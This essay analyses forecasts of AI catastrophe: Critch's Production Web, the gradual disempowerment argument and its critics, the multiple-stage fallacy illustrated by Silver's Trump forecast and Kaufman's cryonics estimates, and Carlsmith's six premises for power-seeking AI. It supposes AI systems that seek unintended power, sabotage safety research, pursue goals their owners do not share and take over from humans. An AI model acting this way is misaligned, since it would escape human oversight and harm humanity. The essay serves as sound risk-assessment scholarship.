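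Critch also warned against treating a number very close to 1 as if it were 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This describes alignment only if small departures accumulate uncorrected. After a thousand multiplications the result is still about 0.90, so a board that checked after every thousand decisions and corrected any departures would lose little. Critch's argument therefore depends on his claim that competition stops boards from checking.

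Christiano wasn't persuaded. He considered it a central example of misalignment when an AI keeps its owners happy with each decision while drifting from what they really want. He also thought that looking after people would cost too little to matter in competition. Suppose the average investor saves 99% of income and one investor saves 95%, spending the rest on human needs. Christiano estimated that the second investor's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. The fall may be smaller. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the second investor's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, and the share falls by less than a third.

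Critch agreed that supporting humans takes few resources in the long run, but thought that ignoring human values would bring a larger advantage early in the takeoff. He imagined two rival cultures, one of which contains a group that puts business efficiency above everything else. The group makes its own culture more productive, and the other copies it to keep up. Christiano asked why this group would gain more influence than people who cared about human welfare and invested just as heavily. Critch suggested that the most ruthless parts of each economy would become very good at making deals with one another, but Christiano didn't see why rival firms would share anything they could sell. Critch gives a convincing reason for boards to loosen their oversight, but a less convincing one for shareholders to end up with nothing.

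Carl Shulman raised a different objection, that governments would step in. A few powers control much of the world economy, and they already regulate companies for reasons far less serious than extinction. Aligned AI advisers would tell these powers' leaders that they would die along with everybody else. Shulman expected governments to respond as they have to the threat of nuclear war, and more effectively than they have to climate change.

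In 2021, Critch gave at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would each gradually give up control of their technology until humans were involuntarily extinct. He put the chance of a unipolar takeover at most at about 3%. He said both figures had fallen significantly over the previous three years, partly because governments had begun to pressure technology companies. The Production Web is only one of the outcomes covered by the 10%.

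### Two failures that both have to happen

The researcher Rohin Shah compared the Production Web with Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which Christiano posted a week later. He thought that both stories involve a failure of coordination and a failure of alignment, and that neither story would be very plausible if people eliminated either failure or made it much less severe. Critch agreed.

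So the core of the story requires both coordination and alignment to fail, however many versions of it there are. But if Critch is right about the boards, these failures are correlated, because companies that can't agree to slow down will also accept worse alignment. In a made-up example, coordination fails with probability 0.5, and alignment is inadequate with probability 0.6 if coordination fails and 0.2 if it doesn't. The probability of both failures is then 0.30, but multiplying their overall probabilities (0.5 and 0.4) gives 0.20, which is a third too low.

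### What surviving a change of detail proves

Critch and Russell reduce the story to four steps:

1. AI spreads while it is useful to the people who use it.
2. Competition gradually transfers control from people to AI, because automated companies work faster and prefer to deal with each other.
3. People can't agree on when, or how much, to slow this down.
4. The companies form a closed loop, have no commercial reason to protect people, and eventually harm them.

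Suppose the probabilities of these steps, each given the ones before it, are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The probability of all four is then about 0.19. If version 1a accounts for a quarter of those futures, its probability is about 0.05. Critch's variations are a good answer to a sceptic who rejects the whole idea because 1a is only 5% likely, which understates the risk by a factor of four. But adding more versions would not raise the total above 0.19, because every version needs the same four steps.

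A weakness in a shared step makes every version less likely. In an admiring review posted under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, one reader complained that nearly all the post's scenarios assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may rebel. If this objection halved the probability of the second step, the total would fall to about 0.09.

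The versions also aren't a fair sample of possible futures, since one person wrote them all to illustrate the same process. Critch has governments fall behind in every version, though in different ways. A version in which the Web formed even though the largest economies had agreed on common rules would be much better evidence that the outcome is robust.

Even the ending is less fixed than the four versions suggest. In the 2023 retelling, people may still shut the network down, though this would cause decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. The alternatives are a war with the companies or extinction before anyone organises a defence. An estimate of the probability of extinction therefore needs one more factor, the probability that a shutdown fails or never happens. The variations in Critch's original post provide no evidence about how large that probability is.

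## The gradual disempowerment argument

In Critch's story, companies stop looking after people once they can do business without them. In January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues extended this worry to culture and the state. Like the economy, both need human labour and thought, and all three respond to deliberate actions such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much the need for human work protects them, because they have never seen a world without that need.

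### Institutions that no longer need people

The argument consists of six claims:

1. Governments, markets and other large social systems mostly produce what people want, but this isn't automatic.
2. People keep them that way through deliberate choices, and because the systems rely on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems rely on people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than humans do.
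5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and may not even be able to feed themselves.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to paying workers. Most people can buy what they want because somebody pays them to work. If AI does the work instead, that money stops reaching them and companies have less reason to make what they want. This could begin before AI replaces anybody. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes teams of people and AI assistants that outcompete people working alone, even though the teams' work reflects human values less well.

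Culture has had a different safeguard. A belief that badly harmed its holders tended to disappear with them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, co-author David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, gave the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected violence and sex and no longer exists. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas could keep a harmful ideology alive no matter how much it hurt its human followers.

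States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers can refuse orders, and a population can revolt as a last resort. A government funded by taxes on AI profits, with automated police and an automated army, would have less reason to fear refusal or revolt. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a *rentier state*, which gets its income from oil or similar sources and so depends less on its citizens. *Position* (2026), a proposal for taxing AI, makes the same comparison and urges governments to pass such taxes before they lose the incentive. Its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries are stronger evidence that a state can ignore its citizens' opinions than that it will let them starve. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one, so the strength of a country's institutions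 when the new income arrives may matter.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, built a bargaining model that shows how long people's usefulness to AI protects them. Humans receive a share of all resources and AI receives the rest. Without human help, AI would keep everything but produce only a fraction θ of what it could with that help. An AI that cares nothing for people will therefore give up less than 1 − θ of the resources to keep them working. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a tenth of them to be as well off as before AI. Suppose also that a tenth is enough to keep human labour and institutions going. Then a deal can benefit both sides only while θ is below 0.9.

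That condition depends on the AI's independence, not its capability. Even if AI became fully independent, people could still hold out for their tenth by threatening to destroy more than a tenth of its output. Mohseni assumes that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable and that such threats lose their force, but notes that AI's dependence on humans might not end if new tasks for them keep appearing.

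### Comparison with the four premises

| Premise | Role in the argument |
|---|---|
| Many owners | The argument needs many competing firms and states, but one developer could supply all of them. |
| Independent goals | The argument doesn't need this in either sense. |
| Weak regulation | Regulation has to fail eventually, and the argument gives a reason why it would. |
| Slow takeoff | The purely gradual version needs this. |

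Weak regulation is the hardest of the four to estimate separately, because the state is one of the systems that drift. Governments could start out strong and fail later, as in Christiano's story, but here they would fail because they no longer want to restrain AI. A forecaster who multiplied by the probability that regulation is weak *at the start* would leave out this possibility.

Slow takeoff matters because a sudden takeover would cut gradual disempowerment short. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is a mixture in which people lose some influence gradually, perhaps until much of the military is automated, and then a coup or a misaligned AI quickly takes the rest.

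The argument also needs premises that aren't among the four. AI has to become better value than people at nearly all work, people have to fail to agree on limits, and their loss of influence has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanence as a separate condition, met only if people lose every realistic means of regaining their influence. A society could depend on AI for almost everything without meeting that condition.

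### If every AI system obeys

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can gradually stop serving people even while each AI system follows its instructions. Duvenaud's example is clickbait. Its makers know what they are producing, but more useful videos get fewer views, and giving every maker an obedient AI wouldn't change that.

It also matters whom the AI obeys. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* is Kulveit's reply to the idea that giving everyone a personal AI would fix the problem. It starts from a hypothetical split in which people have 60% of the world's agency, and corporations and states have 20% each. Kulveit argues that personal AI would help people a little, but corporations and states would have AI too, so nothing guarantees that people would keep their 60%. Mohseni similarly argues that if AI remains a mere tool, the other party in the bargain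 is whoever controls it, and everyone else can lose their leverage to those people.

The gradual disempowerment argument replaces the premise that AI systems disobey with other conditions. If the systems obey, there must be another reason people don't use them to prevent the disaster. Either people can't coordinate, they get no useful warning, or they get one and can't act on it. Dropping a premise from a conjunction can't make the conjunction less likely, but adding these conditions can.

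Suppose AI turns out misaligned with probability 0.5, and in that case people gradually lose control with probability 0.4. Misaligned AI then contributes 0.20 to the total probability of losing control gradually. If obedient AI didn't help people keep control at all, the other half of futures would contribute another 0.20, so dropping the premise that AI is misaligned would double the estimate. If obedient AI usually helped people coordinate in time, reducing the probability of losing control to 0.04, those futures would contribute only 0.02.

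### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between companies, governments and voters can spread damage as well as limit it. People normally expect governments to restrain companies and voters to restrain governments. But companies can use their wealth to sway both governments and voters, and a government can use its control of information to justify seizing property.

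Solving the problem in one part of society can make it worse in another. If AI takes most jobs and the state supports everybody out of taxes on AI, people keep their incomes but come to depend on a government that no longer needs their labor or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Saving the economy can therefore make losing control of the state more likely, whereas keeping control of one system usually helps people keep control of the others.

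It isn't clear which system would fail first. *Memetic Capture* (2026) starts with culture, which distorts politics, which in turn distorts economic regulation. The distorted regulation speeds up the adoption of AI and distorts culture further. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on companies' growing wealth. An estimate that required the economy to fail first would leave out futures in which culture fails first.

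Feedback between the systems can make losing all three more likely. Suppose people have a 0.4 chance of losing control of each system. If the losses were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064. But if losing the economy raises the chance of losing the state to 0.7, and losing both raises the chance of losing culture to 0.85, the chance of all three becomes 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.85, or about 0.24.

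The individual figures can also be too low. With these numbers, the chance of losing the state is 0.4 overall, but only 0.2 if the economy stays under human control. Someone who imagines each failure on its own, with everything else in good order, will tend to write down 0.2 instead of 0.4. The product will then be too small both because it treats the failures as independent and because the figures being multiplied are too low.

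Feedback also makes it more likely that nothing goes wrong. In the same example, the chance of keeping both the economy and the state is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, compared with 0.36 if the two were independent. Tom Davidson, a researcher who has also studied AI-enabled coups, raised this point in the comments on his critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, asking why three systems that reinforce each other and start out in good shape wouldn't keep each other that way. One of the paper's authors thought the feedback could easily make them worsen each other instead. Feedback alone doesn't determine which happens, so the argument needs competition to start the decline.

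In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model humans and AI as evolving populations and find a feedback loop that can either increase or reduce the human population. Humans can repair AI systems after breakdowns, and may favour the ones that have helped them. A larger human population can repair more, so AI systems benefit more from helping humans, and the human population grows further. The same loop can run in reverse once AI can grow without people. If AI can't recover from breakdowns by itself, then under the model's assumptions it can't drive humans to extinction, because human decline weakens AI too. The model leaves out institutions such as parliaments and companies, so it shows that such a loop is possible but not how strong it would be in those institutions.

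Lo and Zhao also found a weakness in the human half of the loop. Working out which AI systems deserve support takes effort, but everyone shares the benefit, so people who skip the effort do better than those who make it. Unless enough people already do this checking, it dies out.

### Would ownership protect people?

Davidson accepts that human wages may disappear but doesn't see why people would lose economic power. If AI earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and AI can invest on their behalf. If AI does earn wages, the ease of copying it may push those wages down to the cost of computing, or governments can tax them. Davidson concludes that wealth could become extremely concentrated, but humans would still own it. Christiano and Larsen made similar objections to the Production Web.

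Kulveit replied that owning a share of the economy is difficult while it is changing radically, and that property is worth only what the state will enforce. Another reply was that someone who loses their savings today can still work, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. These are good reasons to think that ownership would be less secure, though not that every owner would lose their property.

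Duvenaud compared future owners to the English aristocracy, who had land and political connections but missed most of the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. He said they ended up slightly poorer while the country became much richer. He told the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep a small income forever. He worries about what happens later, when growth makes land or energy scarce and an acre that supports one family could run millions of digital minds.

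Kulveit also gave the example of the British monarchy. The state still collects taxes in the king's name, but he can't spend them as he likes. A commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power peacefully. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up power partly because they knew this. On that reading, the example is closer to a violent takeover than to a gradual one.

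Davidson expects rich human consumers to shape culture too, since companies will make what they pay for. Kulveit answered that culture also shapes what consumers want. Another commenter compared this with the French court, which read Voltaire despite his attacks on it because its own supporters were less witty. With AI, every side could produce good writing cheaply, and a pro-human group with 1% of the funding might produce work about as engaging as its rivals'. This is a fair reply to the fear that AI would win by volume, but it assumes people choose what they read and watch.

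### Would leaders take good advice?

Davidson mainly asks how the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China could lose power. If alignment is solved, their AI advisers would warn them of the danger, as Shulman argued about the Production Web. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and AI could help them verify agreements. It is therefore unclear why they would go on competing.

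Duvenaud calls good advice the biggest reason for hope but doubts that it would be enough. Before the First World War, many people saw the danger, and some of their efforts to prevent the war made it more likely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes a scenario where countries agree to slow automation, but any country that cheats takes the market from the rest. One of the paper's authors added that there is no obviously right way to divide the gains from cooperation. Leaders might also knowingly choose a hundred years of wealth and power even though their AI would do as it pleases afterward, and other leaders would have to do the same to keep up.

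Ordinary citizens may never get such good advice. Duvenaud expects governments to forbid AI that could organise an effective protest or coup, and to keep the fully obedient versions for themselves. That explains how most people could lose influence much better than it explains how presidents and chief executives could. Kulveit answers that leaders already serve their institutions more than they control them. Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't notice their loss of influence and change the AI's instructions, and the replies don't answer this convincingly.

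Davidson also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. AI good enough to be safe could do years of research on making itself safer, and if AI sabotaged that research, the result would be the ordinary takeover story. But the author who described the hundred-year bargain expects safe AI to perform much worse than unsafe AI. Companies might then know how to align their systems and still not do it, because they would lose business.

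Davidson then tried to write the best version of the argument. In this scenario there are about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs, and a public that increasingly thinks it is fine for AI to pursue its own projects. Countries can't verify each other's AI, because no country will let a rival's unverified AI inspect its code. People eventually hand nearly everything to AI systems that never sought power but use more than 99% of the resources for things people don't value. Davidson found this more convincing than expected, though still unlikely. The scenario again assumes that AI has goals its owners don't share, and leaves out only the plotting.

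### Time to react

A gradual process gives people years to notice it, and Davidson suggests leaving much of the work on the problem until it is easier to see. Jedlička argues that the expectation of advanced AI will change society before the AI arrives. A rumour can make a sound bank fail if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect to lose their place in society may organise, and the trend may branch or reverse.

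It is hard to know when to react. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, where people have less and less say but may be richer than ever, from *absolute* disempowerment, where they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment could look like an economic boom. The flowchart in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) leads from lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive, so anyone watching only for that outcome would miss relative disempowerment. Early warnings are also ambiguous. Some of the Kulveit paper's authors are working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index, and Duvenaud suggested tracking sexually transmitted diseases, but a fall in cases could mean either that people had stopped meeting each other or that medicine had improved.

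### What the published probabilities cover

Kulveit and colleagues give no probability. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that he put the chance of "doom" at 70% to 80%. By doom he meant that by 2100 the world has lost almost everything he values, whether or not everyone has died. Wiblin had asked how the risk divides between sudden and gradual disempowerment, but Duvenaud gave one figure for all causes, including sudden takeovers, so it isn't an estimate for gradual disempowerment alone.

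Most of the figure also depends on a value judgement. Duvenaud expects competition to replace people with something better at growing. If he considered a future of flourishing competitors valuable, his probability of doom would drop to 5% or 10%, roughly his chance of a bad unipolar outcome in which one stable power imposes bad values on everyone. The other 60 to 75 percentage points are futures that he considers terrible but some people would accept.

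Critch's estimate is narrower because it excludes sudden takeovers and futures where people survive without power. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate of an "additional 50% chance" that humanity gradually hands control to artificial general intelligence after somebody develops it, and that this leads to extinction. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. In 2021 he had put the chance of extinction by a similar route at 10% or more this century.

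Davidson gives only a ratio, guessing that *all* humans losing power despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. If those had a probability of 0.3, the probability of all humans losing power this way would be 0.03. This estimate excludes futures where a few people keep control and everyone else loses it, which Davidson finds much more plausible. Someone who counts those futures as gradual disempowerment would need a much higher number.

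Any of these estimates can also overlap with estimates of faster disasters. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the danger remains in worlds that would have survived the faster threats. Combining the two risks therefore requires the probability of gradual disempowerment in those surviving worlds. If a sudden catastrophe has a probability of 0.3, and gradual disempowerment has a probability of 0.3 in the worlds that escape it, the total is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.51, while adding the two probabilities gives 0.60.

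## Nate Silver's six stages for Trump and the multiple-stage fallacy

Anyone who multiplies the premises of a multipolar failure story will eventually be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, described the fallacy in 2016, using a forecast by Nate Silver as his example. Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, had given Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president, and Trump won it. Critics have since made the same objection to estimates of AI risk, including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's.

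### Six stages at 50% each

Silver published the forecast in August 2015 under the title "Trump's Six Stages of Doom". Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the stages as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of getting through each one. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%, or roughly 2%.

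By March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. By the same logic, he had a 50% chance of passing each of the remaining two, and so a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets (where people bet on events) put it at about 75%. Yudkowsky suggested that the market price meant something like a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and then an 80% chance of winning the convention.

Silver had raised the forecast in the meantime. New America's *Democracy's Revenge* reports a figure of about 5% in September 2015, and Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, reports 12% or 13% in early January. Iowa hadn't voted by then, so at least four stages were left. A 50% chance at each would give Trump only about 6% overall, so Silver had evidently stopped using those odds for every remaining stage.

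One nomination can't show that 2% was the wrong number in August 2015, because events with a 2% chance happen about once in fifty times. Arbital concedes that a low figure may have been reasonable in advance. Hardly anyone else expected Trump to do well either. The political scientist William Mayer admitted in *Why Trump* (2015) that he and most of his colleagues hadn't foreseen it. The result is still some evidence, and it favours a forecaster who said 12% over one who said 2% by six to one, because the first gave the nomination six times the probability.

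The gap between 25% and 75% is a better test of Silver's reasoning, though it isn't conclusive. In August, the 25% had to be an average over all the ways Trump could pass the first four stages, from narrowly to easily. If that average was right, his chance at this point could have been as high as 75% in at most a third of those cases. So the market price is moderate evidence that Silver's figures for the last two stages were too low.

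### Silver's own explanation

In a May 2016 post-mortem, quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, Silver wrote, "We didn't just get unlucky". He thought the biggest mistake was that the early forecasts didn't come from a statistical model. They were what Morris calls "subjective odds" written as percentages. FiveThirtyEight hadn't built a model because the modern nomination process goes back only to 1972 and the data are patchy.

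Silver also thought the starting probability should have been 10% to 12%, a claim Wang (2016) discusses in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*. Raising each stage from 0.5 to 0.7 would have been enough, since 0.7 to the sixth power is about 0.12. An error of only 0.2 at each stage therefore makes the final answer more than seven times too small.

In an interview the next year, Harvard Gazette's *The puzzle in politics and polling* (2017), Silver said FiveThirtyEight had been "kind of winging it" in the primaries. He didn't blame anyone for doubting Trump in June 2015, but thought people still doubting him in November had been too slow to adjust. He also said the primary polls had been fairly accurate about Trump, and he and others had ignored them. Some of the error therefore came from ignoring the polls, not from multiplying probabilities. A forecaster who ignored the polls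 and made one overall guess would probably have been too low as well.

### Failing to update on earlier stages

Yudkowsky's main criticism is that people multiply the wrong probabilities. The chain rule requires using the probability of each stage given that all the earlier ones have happened. He suspected that Silver had imagined Trump collecting delegates in the world as it looked in August, instead of a world where Trump had already made it through the earlier stages to March.

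This can matter a lot. Suppose, with made-up numbers, there was a 90% chance that Republican primaries still worked as they used to, which gave Trump a 0.45 chance at each stage, and a 10% chance that voters had stopped following the party's leaders, which gave him a 0.9 chance at each. Estimated in August, his chance at each stage was 0.495. Multiplying the six chances together gives about 1.5%. The right answer is 0.9 × 0.45⁶ + 0.1 × 0.9⁶, or about 6%, which is about four times as high.

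After four successes, the probability that voters had changed rises from 10% to 64%, and the chance of passing the last two stages is 59%. So a forecaster could reasonably have given Trump a 6% chance in August and a 59% chance in March. Something like this may have happened, since Silver told the Harvard Gazette that Trump's victory suggested FiveThirtyEight's ideas about how the party behaved were "quite wrong".

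For a simple example, suppose all the jelly beans in a jar are the same colour, which is equally likely to be red, green or blue. The chance of drawing 100 blue beans is 1/3, because if the first bean is blue, the rest must be too. Multiplying 1/3 by itself 100 times would wrongly give about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸.

Silver certainly knew about conditional probability, but according to Yudkowsky, knowing the rule isn't enough, because it is hard to change your mind as much about an imagined surprise as about a real one. If you imagine Trump winning four stages, you tend to keep your old picture of the voters and treat the wins as luck, whereas four actual wins would make you look for what you had misunderstood about the voters.

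The Trump case supports this charge better than the others, because the 25% is a conditional probability and there is a market price to compare it with. It is less clear that Silver's trouble was with *imagining* surprises, since by his own account he was also slow to react to real ones.

Failing to condition each stage on the earlier ones makes the answer too low when success at one stage makes success at the next more likely, as it did for Trump. For the four premises of a multipolar story, it could make the answer too low or too high.

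### Overlooking other routes

People may also list a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. Multiplying the probabilities then gives the chance of only one route to the outcome.

Yudkowsky didn't think this had played a critical role in Silver's forecast. Arbital points out that Trump won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth stage. This is partly a point about conditioning again, since a candidate who arrives with a majority of the delegates has very little left to win. But passing the delegate stage may not have been necessary, because a candidate without a majority can still win at a contested convention. Trump didn't need that route, so his nomination is no evidence of how much probability it deserved.

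### Giving every stage a middling probability

The remaining charge is that people are reluctant to give any stage a probability as high as 0.99. They choose middling probabilities instead, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look impossible. Yudkowsky adds that someone who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

The writer Zack Davis gives an example in which the right probability for a claim is 0.9. A sceptic splits the claim into 24 sub-claims that must all be true and gives each a seemingly generous probability of 0.95. Multiplying these together gives only 0.29. To get 0.9, each probability would have to be about 0.996. Few people could tell whether they were 95% or 99.6% sure of something, but here that difference determines whether the whole claim comes out as likely or unlikely.

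You can consistently assign 0.95 to each of the 24 sub-claims and 0.9 to the whole if the sub-claims nearly always fail together. The *conditional* probabilities then average about 0.996. Davis's example therefore also shows why correlation matters, and somebody who sees only the final 0.29 can't tell which of the two mistakes produced it.

Yudkowsky thought that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to the fallacy. Without a market to back them up, 90% for the delegates and 80% for the convention would have sounded reckless. Some readers objected in the comments that people are usually overconfident, not underconfident. But a forecast can be underconfident at each stage and overconfident overall, because the probabilities are multiplied. Silver gave each of the six stages 50%, which implied a 98% chance that Trump would lose the nomination.

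Silver's 50% estimates for all six stages look like an example of this habit. They don't prove it, because he may have had good reasons for each one, and the early stages were over before anyone could compare his figures with market prices for them. In his post-mortem, Silver explained his forecast differently. He had once criticised experts for being too sure that Herman Cain would lose the 2012 nomination, and Cain dropped out a month later. He wrote that by 2015 he had "over-learned" that lesson and become an overconfident expert himself.

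The same trick can also make an outcome look too likely. A reader of *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* calculated that if an outcome has 100 independent routes, each with a probability of 1%, its total probability is 63%. So a person who refuses to go below 1% for any route can make anything look likely by listing enough of them. The same problem can arise when someone answers a conjunctive argument about AI with a long list of disjunctive routes.

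### In defence of multiplying

The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying the right conditional probabilities can't give the wrong answer. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, jokes that people who think otherwise commit the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy". Byrnes agrees that Yudkowsky has found real mistakes, namely treating optional stages as required and failing to condition properly. But he complains that many people remember only the fallacy's name and reject any argument that has stages.

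Yudkowsky comes close to rejecting the method outright. He says he has never reasoned this way and advises everyone else not to. The theorem can't settle that disagreement, because he worries that people can't supply the numbers to put into it.

Good forecasters apparently do break questions down. A comment under Yudkowsky's post quotes someone who made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, and recalled that the top forecasters did this "all the time". This is one person's memory, and it doesn't show that the habit made those forecasters good, but it does make it hard to believe that the habit is ruinous.

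The blogger Jeff Kaufman gave the most detailed defence in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He was replying to Yudkowsky, who had called Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people's brains in the hope of reviving them later) an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy.

He pointed to a footnote saying that each probability was conditional on the earlier steps having gone well. For instance, he thought it fairly unlikely that simulating a person would be too expensive, because a society that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He had also considered reviving the body itself instead of simulating the person, but gave this less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are so toxic. He admitted that his first version had too many steps labelled "other", which together had a 75% chance of causing failure, and said he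 had since fixed this. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, saying that he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up.

Kaufman conceded that it is hard to update far enough on imagined successes, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. Another commenter showed how the problem might affect his numbers. Kaufman's figures implied about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen properly and stay frozen. If that happened, one likely explanation is that cryonics had become large and successful. Somebody would then be much more likely to develop the technology for reviving people, so several later probabilities should change at once. Probably no one could make all those adjustments across some two dozen steps.

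His data do contradict the claim that a long list forces a low result. In *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012), he reported asking a group on a bus to go through 24 possible causes of failure. The six sets of answers, including his own, gave chances of success ranging from 65% to about 1 in 1,500. The person at 65% gave an average probability of about 0.98 for getting past each problem, so at least one person was willing to give high probabilities.

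Kaufman's estimate was at the bottom of the range, and one answer accounts for much of that. He gave a 95% chance that present methods of freezing don't preserve enough of the brain, largely because of a neuroscientist's comment. The most optimistic person gave this 0%. Without that step, Kaufman's estimate would have been about 1 in 75. They disagreed about whether freezing preserves enough of the brain, and shortening the list wouldn't have removed that disagreement.

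In the comments, Yudkowsky called the exercise a "bias-manipulating 'unpacking' trick" because dividing failure into small categories makes people give it more total probability. He said he could make cryonics look almost certain by dividing up the routes to success instead. Someone replied that listing the steps also protects against the planning fallacy, where people forget how many things could go wrong, and that it would be better to unpack both success and failure than neither. Unpacking both seems right to me for AI forecasts, which often unpack only one side.

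### Experiments on breaking questions down

Psychologists have long known that people also misjudge conjunctions when they estimate them directly, often by guessing too high, whereas Yudkowsky worries about estimates that are too low. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) gave people more experience with the separate events that made up a conjunction. The participants' estimates then tracked the true probabilities more closely but were still too high. So a forecaster who judges a whole story at once instead of multiplying can still overestimate its probability.

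MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested whether multiplying parts helps people estimate quantities. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and randomly assigned them to estimate each number directly or to estimate parts that were then multiplied. Six of the ten problems had answers in the millions or billions, and multiplying improved the estimates for five of those six, sometimes by a lot. People who directly estimated the yearly number of American car accidents were typically wrong by a factor of 93, while those who estimated the parts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.9.

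For three of the four problems with small answers, multiplying estimates of the parts was less accurate than guessing the answer directly. Direct guesses about yearly immigration from Argentina were off by a factor of about 5, and estimates made by multiplying were off by a factor of about 47. People were as unsure about the parts of that problem as about the answer, and their errors weren't independent. MacGregor and Armstrong note that if two parts are both 20% too high, the product is 44% too high.

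These were quantities, not probabilities, so the result carries over only loosely. But it suggests testing whether anyone can estimate the four premises better than the probability of the whole story. "Weak regulation" may well fail that test. The same error can also affect several premises at once, for example if a forecaster is too optimistic about human institutions in general.

An experiment on probabilities was more encouraging. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by way of a related event. With the second method, a student might judge how likely a claim is if the related event is true, how likely it is if the event is false, and how likely the event itself is. A formula then combines these answers. The second method was more accurate, gave more consistent answers when students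 repeated the questionnaire, and produced fewer overly extreme probabilities.

That last benefit depends on the kind of decomposition. The formula takes a weighted average of two cases, so the result always lies between them, whereas multiplying a chain of stages pushes the result towards zero. The experiment is therefore good evidence for considering both the worlds where a premise holds and those where it doesn't, but much weaker evidence for multiplying six stages in a row.

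AI forecasters also seem to benefit from breaking questions down. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) generated 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and tested the method on some of them. Forecasting subquestions first improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Part of the gain may have come from the extra research that went into the subquestions. The system also made an overall judgement after reading the subquestion forecasts, rather than multiplying them, so it could ignore a stage that turned out not to matter.

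## Joe Carlsmith's six premises and Nate Soares's reply

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, multiplied the probabilities of six premises and reached about 5% for a catastrophe by 2070. He made each probability conditional on the earlier premises, and cited both Yudkowsky's warning about the multiple-stage fallacy and Kaufman's defence. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works, thought this estimate was far too low and partly blamed the fallacy.

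### Six premises and an estimate of 5%

Carlsmith considered one kind of disaster, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and people permanently lose control. The systems he had in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make plans and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

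| Premise (by 2070) | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
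| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good the future could be. | 95% | 5.1% |

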